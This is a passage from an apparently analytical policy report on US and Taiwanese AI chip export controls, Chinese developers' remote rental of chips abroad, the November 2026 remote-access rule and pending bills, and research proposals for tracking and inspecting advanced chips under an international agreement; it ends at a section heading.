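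A fraud charge is useful because prosecutors only have to prove that the distributor lied to its supplier. They do not have to prove a breach of American law, or even where the servers ended up. The charge would not work against a distributor who made no false statement, or one whose supplier knew the truth.

The United States can also act against a Singaporean company without waiting for a local court. On 23 November 2026 it put Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on its trade blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026). The listing cuts off new American supplies but does not give anyone the right to remove the chips either company already has.

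Taiwan has the most control over production because TSMC makes the chips there. Exporters need a permit for goods that the government classes as strategic high-tech commodities, and sending them to a restricted destination without one can bring up to five years in prison. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to its list of companies that exporters may supply only with government approval. Investigators had earlier found a TSMC-made component in one of Huawei's AI processors, although TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020.

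Taiwanese prosecutors also pursue the theft of chipmaking secrets. In August 2025 they charged three people, including a former TSMC employee, over the alleged theft of secrets about the company's most advanced production process. The case did not involve smuggled chips or a Chinese buyer. But a competitor could gain more from such secrets than from a small shipment of H200s, because it could use them to improve every chip it made.

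### Do the obstacles help Huawei?

Huang has argued for years that American restrictions strengthen Nvidia's Chinese competitors. In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December, he warned that restricting American suppliers could give Huawei a protected home market in which to expand, EconoTimes reports. He compared this to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became a leading supplier. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, disagrees and opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

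Chinese suppliers have gained market share in China. The market research firm IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards sold there in 2025, of which Chinese companies supplied about 41% and Nvidia about 55%. Huawei alone supplied about 812,000. James describes Chinese chips as having cornered the market by August 2026, and Huang has told investors that Nvidia's share fell from 95% to zero. Huang's figure of zero overstates the change because it leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already had and the large number that smugglers brought in.

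The events of 2026 count against Huang's argument. Washington had approved far more H200s than Beijing would let in, so the protection came mostly from China's own government. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited by Technopolis News, says Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. The day after Huang's return, the state-backed Global Times warned readers not to expect the United States to ease its restrictions and called for greater self-reliance. More American licences would probably not have restored Nvidia's Chinese market.

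Still, American policy helped Beijing argue for self-reliance. After H20 sales were interrupted in 2025, even a manager who prefers Nvidia's chips might reasonably order some from Huawei as insurance.

The main reply to Huang is that Huawei cannot quickly make more chips when demand rises. Suppose Chinese companies want 2 million advanced chips in a year and Huawei can make 600,000. Buyers are 1.3 million chips short if Beijing lets in 100,000 H200s and 1.4 million short if it blocks them, but Huawei sells 600,000 either way. Blocking imports raises Huawei's sales only once Huawei has chips it would otherwise struggle to sell.

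Huawei appears to be short of manufacturing capacity. The United States and its allies keep China from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, so Chinese factories must use older machines that take more steps and produce more faulty chips. The United States also restricts China's purchases of high-bandwidth memory, which every leading AI processor needs. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who favours strict controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's 2026 output would have about 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

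By holding back the 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong, Beijing may have kept from its own companies more processing power than a full year's planned production of Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 910C. Those H200s have a total TPP of about 9.5 billion. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Each 910C performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 12,800, so the planned output had a total TPP of about 7.7 billion.

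Chinese companies' purchases also suggest that local chips are not yet an adequate replacement. According to a Reuters report summarised by AsiaOne, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. They probably would not have done this if Huawei could supply all the chips they wanted. However, the orders may not all be delivered, and Beijing could block these cards as well.

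Huang's argument becomes more persuasive over several years. Guaranteed customers give Huawei money for research, and engineers who have to use its chips will improve the software for them. But China's government would very likely pay for much of this even if Nvidia could sell freely, and the money buys fewer chips while the best manufacturing equipment is unavailable. Controls on that equipment therefore probably affect Chinese output more than any condition attached to the H200. The grey-market price of an H200 server should help show how long this lasts. If it falls while the chips in Hong Kong stay where they are, Chinese processors are probably starting to replace Nvidia's.

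## Renting chips across borders

A Chinese developer that can't import enough Nvidia chips can rent them in another country and use them over a network, which is known as remote access. The chips never enter China, so the developer needs no Chinese import approval and nobody pays the American tariff. Until November 2026, the rental generally needed no American licence either.

### Using a chip without holding it

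To train a model on rented chips, a developer sends its program and training data to the data centre, and the operator assigns it a group of chips. Engineers in Beijing can then start and monitor the run remotely, and download the model's weights when training ends. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top openly published models at around 1 terabyte. Copying that much data over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes (8,000 gigabits ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 800 seconds).

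The training data can be much larger, but it doesn't have to travel over a network. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, and they planned to take the finished model home.

US export law mainly covers chips that move or pass to a new user or use, but a cloud company that rents out a chip normally keeps it in the same rack. In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity is not in itself an export, because the provider sends the customer no controlled goods, software or technology. Avellar and Grunewald found that in July 2026 export rules still did not directly regulate cloud access.

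BIS had two indirect controls on renting. It could attach conditions to a chip licence, such as the list of remote users that the January 2026 rule requires. It could also restrict the activities of US persons. A US person who helps train a model for a Chinese company may need a licence if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Neither control prevented a Malaysian company with Nvidia chips from renting them to a Chinese company training an ordinary chatbot.

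### What Chinese companies have rented

Press investigations have identified several large deals:

| Customer | Location | Chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Jakarta, Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | Wall Street Journal, November 2025 |
| Tencent | Osaka, Japan | A large part of about 15,000 Blackwell chips | Financial Times, December 2025 |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s, planned | Wall Street Journal, March 2026 |

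In each case a company from outside China was to own the chips. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought the Jakarta servers for about $100 million. Tencent used the Osaka chips through an intermediary, which had a contract with the Japanese company Datasection. In Malaysia, the cloud company Aolani was to install the hardware for ByteDance at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. Because the Chinese customers only rented the chips, the headquarters rule did not apply.

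The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres. It linked the growth in this business to April 2025, when the United States halted sales of the H20.

The three deals in the table cover up to 53,300 Blackwell chips. If each has the TPP of a B200, they match the processing power of about 121,000 H200s, roughly six times the 20,000 that had reportedly reached China under licence by August 2026. Without ByteDance's plan, the total is equivalent to about 39,000 H200s. Tencent may not have used every chip in Osaka, but other deals have probably gone unreported.

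Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, may have been a much larger supplier. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the company is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies. Letting a company in Shanghai use a chip in Malaysia was generally lawful, although moving the same chip to Shanghai without a licence was a crime.

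### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this with the rule it published on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to or for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The words "or for" presumably cover arrangements like Tencent's, in which an intermediary signs the contract. BIS says the rule aims to bring protections for remote access closer to the controls on shipping chips. Unusually, its press statement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

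BIS controls the rental of chips by controlling their supply. If Nvidia or a server maker sends B200s to a data centre in Johor that will provide significant computing to ByteDance, the shipment needs a licence, even if the buyer is entirely Malaysian. American operators appear to need one too, because their exemption in Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries with a higher risk of diversion applies to a separate requirement for a licence to send any such chips there.

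The rule's effect on chips that were already abroad is less clear. Datasection's chips in Osaka don't have to cross another border before Tencent can use them. BIS could argue that taking on a large Chinese customer changes a chip's end use and is therefore an in-country transfer. That argument would be weaker if the customer was already renting the chips before the rule. However, an operator that ignored BIS would risk losing its supply of new chips, so some operators may end lawful contracts as a precaution.

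The starting date is also uncertain. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule took effect on publication, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips at overseas* (2026) reports that operators have 90 days to comply. Both could be right if BIS delayed only the part about data centres. That part would then apply from mid-February 2027.

A Chinese company can still try to rent chips located in the United States. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), describes the new controls as covering "certain foreign data center activities". A chip that goes from Taiwan to a data centre in Virginia and stays there is never exported from the United States, so a control based on exports does not apply to it. On 8 December Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent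 to close this gap, according to CBS News' *Cotton presses Bessent to close U.S. data center loophole for Chinese firms* (2026). Cotton argued that a data centre's location should not determine whether the safeguards apply.

The omission makes some sense for security, because US investigators can obtain the records of a data centre in Virginia with a court order, and officials can order the operator to stop. But the Chinese customer can download its model from Virginia as easily as from Johor.

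### What Congress would add

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate the use of a chip directly. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, a page on the bill-tracking site The Lobby, and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee.

U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, the text that the House passed, adds remote access to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act covers. The definition has several parts:

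- A foreign person gains access to an item under US jurisdiction.
- The person does so through a network, such as the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than the item's location.
- The access is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent.
- The Commerce Secretary has determined that use of the item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

The definition doesn't require the chip and its user to be in different countries, so BIS could regulate a Chinese company's use of chips in Virginia. It could also regulate the use of chips that reached Osaka or Johor years earlier, provided they were under US jurisdiction. "Foreign person" is a broad term that includes a French bank as well as Tencent. Someone who asks a chatbot a question arguably gains access to the chip that runs the chatbot. The law relies on the Secretary's determination to exclude such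 cases, so its reach depends largely on how carefully the Secretary defines the risk.

The bill would extend the penalties for illegal exports to remote access. Negligence would be enough for a civil penalty, but the bill expressly keeps the higher standard of intent for criminal cases. Commerce would have to inform two congressional committees of planned regulations and their likely economic effects, but would not need the committees' approval.

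The bill would not by itself stop any rental. It lists no chips, sets no size threshold and does not specify how cloud companies should check their customers. A coalition letter published by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, describes the bill as requiring American providers to adopt "know-your-customer" controls. The House text contains no such requirement, though BIS could use its new authority to impose one.

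The annual defence bill goes further. Faisal reports that its AI Overwatch Act now has language on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, who also sponsors the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act. Most importantly, the defence bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, while the House bill would mostly leave that choice to the department, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

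The safeguard in the act's July version was considerably narrower, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Before licensing exports of less advanced chips, Commerce would have to certify that they would not "facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties". That would affect the sale of H200s to a Chinese cloud company but not the rental of B200s in Malaysia. The licence requirement, like the rest of the defence bill, is not yet law.

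### What a cloud provider would have to do

A cloud company can comply only if it knows who its customers are. Many providers ask for little more than an email address and a payment card, which isn't enough to trace a customer's parent company. Avellar and Grunewald describe checks that BIS could require for large customers. The provider would record the customer's registration number, owners and senior managers, then check the names against US blacklists. The customer would declare its planned use, and an auditor with local knowledge would check whether that fits the customer's real business.

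They rate the identity checks as moderately effective. They rate the check on the customer's business as weak because a Chinese company can set up or buy a front company with a plausible reason to need many chips, such as a Singaporean start-up that claims to train medical models.

The provider could also measure how much computing each customer uses:

Computing used = peak speed × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

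Suppose a customer rents 10,000 B200s for 90 days. Each has a peak speed of 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the training program achieves 40% of that:

2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 10,000 ≈ 7 × 10^25 operations

California's AI safety law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and this customer would pass that level after about 129 days. The provider can calculate this from its billing records without reading the customer's program or data.

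A customer can defeat the measurement by dividing its work among providers. If it rented 2,500 chips from each of four providers, each would report only about 1.75 × 10^25 operations. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Splitting a single training run would slow it down, because chips in different data centres exchange data much more slowly, but a developer could still train four smaller models or run separate experiments.

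A large cloud company could afford these duties. Checking 500 large customers at $20,000 each would cost $10 million, about what 10,000 B200s earn in two weeks at $3 per chip per hour. A small provider would find the duties harder to afford, and it would also have more to lose from turning away a Chinese customer that used half its data center.

### Four ways to get 10,000 chips

The table compares the options for a Chinese developer that needs 10,000 chips in December 2026. It assumes prices of $30,000 for an H200 and $25,000 for Huawei's Ascend 910C, and a rent of $3 an hour for a B200.

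| Option | Permission needed | Cost | Delay | Who could cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import H200s | BIS licence and Chinese import approval | $300 million, plus up to $75 million in duty | Unknown, since Nvidia has stopped shipping | Beijing at the border; after delivery, Washington could stop only support and new supplies |
| Place H200s in Hong Kong | BIS licence, and in practice Beijing's consent | The same, plus a site with about 18 megawatts of power | Probably a year or more without a ready site | Beijing directly; Washington as above |
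| Rent B200s abroad | None before November 2026; now a BIS licence for the chips the data centre receives | $263 million a year, including power and buildings | Weeks if chips are free and the operator will accept the customer; otherwise as long as licensing takes | The operator, the host government or Washington, within hours |
| Buy Ascend 910Cs | No foreign permission in practice | $250 million | Months, depending on Huawei's production | Huawei or Beijing; Washington only through the supply of memory and equipment |

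Each row covers 10,000 chips, but the chips differ in processing power. Measured by TPP, 10,000 B200s are equivalent to about 22,700 H200s, and 10,000 Ascend 910Cs to about 8,100. Adjusted for this, the rent is about $11,600 a year for the processing power of one H200. Buying an H200 and paying the full duty costs about $9,400 a year over four years, but the owner must also pay for the server, the building and the electricity. Renting therefore costs about as much as buying, and the developer doesn't have to pay $375 million upfront.

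About 600,000 H200s are reportedly already in Hong Kong, but a developer can't buy 10,000 of them from a warehouse without its own licence. If the licence for those chips names Tencent as the ultimate consignee, a sale to another company is an in-country transfer, which BIS reviews under a presumption of denial.

Chinese chips are the only option that doesn't depend on a US government decision. But they carry some legal risk for a developer with business abroad, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend range, could violate US export rules. The developer's engineers would also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, which could take longer than getting the Chinese chips delivered.

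A year earlier, renting would have been the obvious choice for training a large model, because it offered the best chips soonest and required nobody's permission. The new licence requirement makes renting a much less certain option, particularly for a famous company that can't hide its identity. A sensible developer would now probably order Chinese chips for everyday work and keep any existing foreign contract for as long as the operator honours it.

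### Have the rules moved computing?

Data on where the world's AI computing is located show little sign that custody rules have moved it. Researchers at Epoch AI and other institutions found that, in March 2025, the United States held about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in their dataset and China about 15%. Companies owned about 80% of the dataset's total performance. The dataset covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have good reasons to hide their supercomputers, so China's true share could be quite different.

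A second calculation gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's work on smuggling implies that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Its count of chip sales put the world total at more than 15 million, so China's share was at most about 13%. A handful of American companies, led by Google, own more than half of the total. Barnett adds that most of this capacity, weighted by performance, is in relatively few large data centres.

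The three rental deals, equal to about 121,000 H200s, come to less than 1% of the world total. Even if the real amount of offshore rental were five times higher, it would still be less than 5% of the world total, but it would equal about 30% of the computing power inside China. The companies that rent are also among China's leading developers. Counting chips by location therefore understates how much computing power Chinese companies can use.

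There is good evidence that American policy sent Chinese demand abroad, but the January rule was probably not the main cause. The Indonesian and Japanese deals came before it, and the Financial Times traced the growth to the H20 halt nine months earlier. The main cause seems to have been the outright refusal to sell. The January rule might have brought some demand back to China by making H200s available. ByteDance's plan for 36,000 chips in Malaysia was reported two months after the rule took effect, but the parties had probably negotiated much of it earlier, so it is only weak evidence that the rule failed to bring demand back.

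Some of the chips in Malaysia would have gone there even without export controls. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed only gradually from 2022, and developers moved to the Malaysian state of Johor, where land and electricity were cheaper.

The November rule should be a better test because it treats similar data centres differently depending on who owns them and who rents them. If it works as written, American companies should own a growing share of new capacity in Malaysia, and Chinese companies should rent less there. If Chinese companies rent more in countries with few inspectors, or through newly formed companies in Japan, that would suggest the business had only moved.

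### Visible and revocable, or given away?

Supporters of allowing rental can argue that it gives Washington much more control than a sale. A rented chip stays in a known building outside China, and the operator has records of who used it and for how long. The operator can also close the account if the customer turns out to work for the Chinese military, whereas Washington can't cut off access to an H200 that has been sold to a buyer in Shanghai.

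However, the records are only as reliable as the company that keeps them. An operator that earns most of its data centre income from one Chinese customer has little incentive to ask awkward questions, and an intermediary can hide the customer's name even from an honest operator. US officials would need a right to see the records, which an ordinary rental contract does not give them.

The more serious objection is that a customer who is cut off can keep what the chips have already produced. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on only a few. Once a developer has copied the weights to China, it no longer needs the foreign data centre. Stopping a run early is only a partial remedy, because developers save copies of a model throughout training. If an operator closed the account on day 60 of a 90-day run, the developer could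 keep two thirds of the work and continue on other chips.

The power to cut off access is more useful against inference than against training. A company that runs a popular chatbot on rented chips needs them every day, so losing them would interrupt the service. But because Beijing is steering inference towards Chinese processors, Chinese developers most want to use chips abroad for training, which a later cutoff affects least.

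If the United States wants to keep Chinese companies from training the most capable models, unlimited rental defeats much of the purpose of restricting sales. Rental is better than a sale when officials would accept the training but want to be able to end the arrangement. BIS's decision to regulate "significant" computing is a reasonable compromise because it exempts small customers but covers anyone who needs 10,000 chips.

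The rule may also increase smuggling. At October 2026 server prices, an H200 cost roughly $112,500 on the Chinese grey market. Renting a B200, which has more than twice the processing power, for four years at $3 an hour would cost about $105,000, including electricity. Renting was a much better deal while it was legal. Developers who can no longer rent will have more reason to buy smuggled chips, for which the United States will have no billing records.

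## Proposals to place all advanced chips under custody

The custody rules now in force or before Congress apply to particular chips, buyers or destinations. Several groups of researchers have proposed supervising nearly every advanced chip in the world. In the fullest version, an authority would track each chip's location from the factory until its destruction, and most chips would be kept in buildings that inspectors could enter. No government has adopted such a system. Even the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department decide whether to record where exported chips are.

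### What the proposals are for

The proposals share many methods but differ in their aims, and the aim determines how many missing chips a system can tolerate.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) mainly want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, but would let the great powers keep theirs. They expect the United States and China to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any attempt to monopolise superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Their custody system extends export licensing, so BIS could run much of it under domestic law.

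*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement. Scher and Thiergart wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous. They offer a range of methods instead of a single system, and they assume a much stronger opponent, a government willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating.

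*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would let governments stop any training run above a set amount of computation. The proposal includes tracking chips, limiting how many chips factories could make, and building limits on computation into the hardware.

Barnett, also at MIRI, wants to ensure that governments could still impose a halt later, but doesn't ask for one now, so the recommended steps are fairly modest. For example, governments could limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to rent from large data centres instead.

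The most detailed design is a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, possibly for decades, and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The training runs for some existing models exceeded the higher limit. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

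### From manufacture to destruction

Custody would begin at the factory. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving each chip a cryptographic identifier at manufacture and recording its serial number, owners, location and declared use in a worldwide registry. Inspectors would compare the registry with factory output, customs documents and purchase records. Under the draft treaty, monitoring would also cover memory production, testing, packaging and assembly, and a plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate the most advanced chips, which makes monitoring more practical.

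Most of those chips come from Taiwan, which China would be very unlikely to accept as a signatory. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of nuclear inspections. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

The next step is to record every transfer. Hendrycks and colleagues would have sellers apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned resale. Companies with a good record could skip the licence if they reported each resale or move. Under the stricter draft treaty, a government would have to announce any move at least 14 days ahead, even within its own borders, and wait for approval from the treaty's technical body. Inspectors could watch the move, and for an international shipment both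 governments would agree on the route and handover with that body. The January 2026 rule, by comparison, supervises a single journey and requires no record of individual chips.

The treaty would then give each country 120 days to move its large clusters into declared facilities. This would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. A company could keep one standard eight-chip H200 server without declaring it, but two in the same building would exceed the memory limit because they have 2,256 gigabytes in total. Governments would update their lists of clusters every 90 days.

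Gathering chips in declared facilities would not make them state property. Large data centres could stay in place under their current owners if inspectors had access. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it over a network, as cloud customers already do. If the US government seized chips, the Constitution would require it to compensate their owners.

Inside the facilities, inspectors would count chips and check the identifiers of a random sample. Scher and Thiergart also propose that inspectors install their own cameras and watch what passes through the gates. Hendrycks and colleagues propose cameras that reveal tampering, like those that nuclear inspectors use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists periodic inspections separately from continuous monitoring, which also covers the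 time between visits.

Cameras can't show what a chip is calculating. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. They include on-chip meters that count operations. These meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Signal-based location checks are closer to ready, but they don't show what a chip is calculating either. Scher and Thiergart argue, however, that inspectors with physical access can often make up for missing technology. Ansari adds that a seal need not be unbreakable if breaking it leaves evidence.

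The draft treaty would count a broken or obsolete chip as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction, and would ban salvaging parts without permission. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar checks to keep supposedly defunct chips from returning to the market.

### A balance sheet for a million chips

Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with this kind of record. The operator of a plant starts from the last count, adds what has arrived or been produced, and subtracts what has left. The result is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. Staff then measure what is actually there, and inspectors check the measurement. The IAEA calls the gap "material unaccounted for":

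Unexplained difference = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured stock

The agency compares this difference with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could be enough to make a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. In 2005 the operator of Britain's Sellafield site reported a difference of 29.6 kg of plutonium, or 3.7 significant quantities, and said there was no sign that any had left the site. Such differences are common where plutonium flows through pipes as a liquid, because every measurement has some error.

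The same sum works for chips. The figures below are invented, with 0.5% of a million chips missing at the end of the year.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Count at the start of the year | 900,000 |
| New deliveries | +150,000 |
| Approved transfers to other countries | −30,000 |
| Certified destruction | −20,000 |
| Book inventory | 1,000,000 |
| Count at the end of the year | 995,000 |
| Unexplained difference | 5,000 |

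Chips are much easier to account for than liquid plutonium because inspectors can count them one by one. A missing chip therefore can't be a measurement error, though it could be a clerical one. Staff at the American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its chips a year. At that rate, a million chips would produce about 4,500 failures a year. If operators threw these away without certificates, that alone would explain most of the gap. A smuggler could give the same explanation for stolen chips, which is why the treaty's rule on destruction is so strict.

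Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a random sample. If the missing chips were spread evenly through the inventory, a sample of 600 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The sample would give only a rough idea of how many were missing, so a full count would have to follow.

### What 5,000 missing chips could do

There is no agreed significant quantity for chips. The closest equivalent is the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s, which was set partly because a cluster of that size would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. The 5,000 missing chips are more than 300 times that limit.

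Suppose they are all H100s, someone has gathered them in one building, and a training program achieves 40% of their peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second:

5,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10^18 operations per second

| Amount of training | Operations | Time on 5,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| The draft treaty's limit | 10^24 | 6 days |
| GPT-4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4 months |
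| GPT-5 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 13 months |
| The threshold in California's AI safety law | 10^26 | 19 months |

The chips could also run an existing model. If one copy of a leading open model needs 16 H100s, 5,000 chips could run about 300 copies, each serving many users at once.

How alarming this is depends on what the custody system is for. Five thousand chips are well under a thousandth of the world's AI computing power, so losing them would barely affect the balance between the United States and China. But Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent a terrorist group from getting chips like these. If the system enforced a treaty banning training above 10^24 operations, five thousand chips would be enough for a serious violation within a week.

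A fixed percentage is also a poor standard for a growing stock of chips. The world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s at the end of 2025. If 0.5% of those went missing and one developer got them all, that developer would have 75,000 H100 equivalents, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under six weeks. Scher and colleagues likewise write that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

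### Chips that nobody registered

A balance sheet of chips depends on an accurate opening count, but millions of chips have already been sold without any central record. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 4% of the world total. If the owners never declared those chips, they would be missing from the opening count and the accounts would show no discrepancy.

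Scher and colleagues would look for chips using sales records, power consumption data, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The servers in a building with 5,000 H100s would draw about 6 megawatts, which is not unusual for an industrial site.

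Production records offer a better starting point than owners' declarations. If factories recorded making 15 million chips and owners declare 14 million, investigators know they have a million chips to account for, even if they don't know where to look. Similarly, after South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, IAEA inspectors checked the country's declaration against years of old production records. Chips also wear out or become obsolete, so the unregistered stock should shrink once new chips go straight into a registry. But this would take years, and a treaty that slowed the development of better chips would keep the old ones useful for longer.

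Governments may be harder to police than smugglers. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban could stockpile chips beforehand or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union did accept intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But they had far fewer missiles than there are chips, and a missile is much harder to hide than a server. A registry is therefore likely to work better against private companies than against a major government that has decided to cheat.

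### Training spread over many small sites

The draft treaty relies on the assumption that a serious training run needs a large cluster. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, tested this by simulating training over ordinary internet connections, using only sites small enough to stay off the treaty's register. A developer with about two years could reach 10^24 operations with $1.6 million of hardware and 10^25 with $31 million. Reaching 10^26 would cost $3.8 billion.

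Someone with the 5,000 missing H100s would have to divide them among at least 313 sites to stay below the register's limit. Rahman estimates that a run of 10^25 operations costs about three times as much when spread across many sites as it does at one. If the time also tripled, matching GPT-4's training would take about a year instead of four months. The model would probably be worse too. In Rahman's example at that scale, it is only as good as one trained in a single data centre with a little over a third of the computation.

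The larger figures are uncertain because the biggest published run of this kind used only about 5 × 10^23 operations. Rahman had to extrapolate from there, and future methods could do better or worse. It is much more certain that a developer could exceed the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, which is only about twice the computation of that run.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart suggested slowing the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could run existing models but could not easily join a large training run. This defence has already lost much of its value because newer training methods need about a hundredth of the bandwidth, as Al Ramiah and colleagues noted in 2025. Rahman rejects limits on ordinary internet speeds because they would burden everyone and do little to stop a government.

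Rahman's main answer is to track the chips. Spreading a training run across many sites takes more chips than doing it in one place, so the run is harder to hide from a good registry. People also have to buy, install and repair equipment at hundreds of sites, and any of them could report the run for a reward. A limit on memory as well as processing power would raise the hardware cost of a 10^25 run by roughly half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The draft treaty now includes such a limit. Inspectors should visit several suspected sites at the same time, because a run could survive the loss of one.

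Rahman rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against private developers but only moderately effective against states, and rates whistleblower rewards as weak against states. The study is therefore a good argument against relying on satellites to find large buildings, but a much weaker one against tracking chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart had already recommended such tracking, partly because sites with about 5,000 chips each might combine.

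### Algorithms that need fewer chips

Better training methods are a more serious problem, because they make every missing chip more useful. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, two years from now 5,000 chips could do what 45,000 can do today. At the highest rate, they could do what 300,000 can do today after only one year.

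Progress can also come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. After another jump of that size, the holder of the 5,000 missing H100s could take under three months, instead of 19, to match a model that now takes 10^26 operations to train. Regulators might have little warning of such a jump and less time to adjust than they would with steady progress.

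A regulator could respond by lowering the limits. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower them immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. But lower limits mean supervising smaller clusters, and eventually the system would have to include home computers, which Scher and colleagues themselves consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

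They also propose restricting research into more capable general AI. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so interviews and whistleblowers might reveal a secret project. Restricting research would be far more intrusive than counting chips and would not remove methods that researchers have already published. It would also become much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

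Researchers need chips to find out which new methods work. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that leading AI companies spend far more on computing power than on researchers. A group with 5,000 chips would therefore probably discover fewer new methods than a company with a million. Custody could slow the discovery of methods that undermine it, but only if it covered the leading laboratories as well as smugglers.

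Custody of large clusters also loses much of its value once a dangerous model exists. Barnett notes that nobody can reliably prove that a developer has deleted every copy, and a few chips may be enough to run one. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and untracked hardware as difficult to recover, which is a reason to start tracking chips before a government is sure it wants a halt.

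### Power over everyone else's chips

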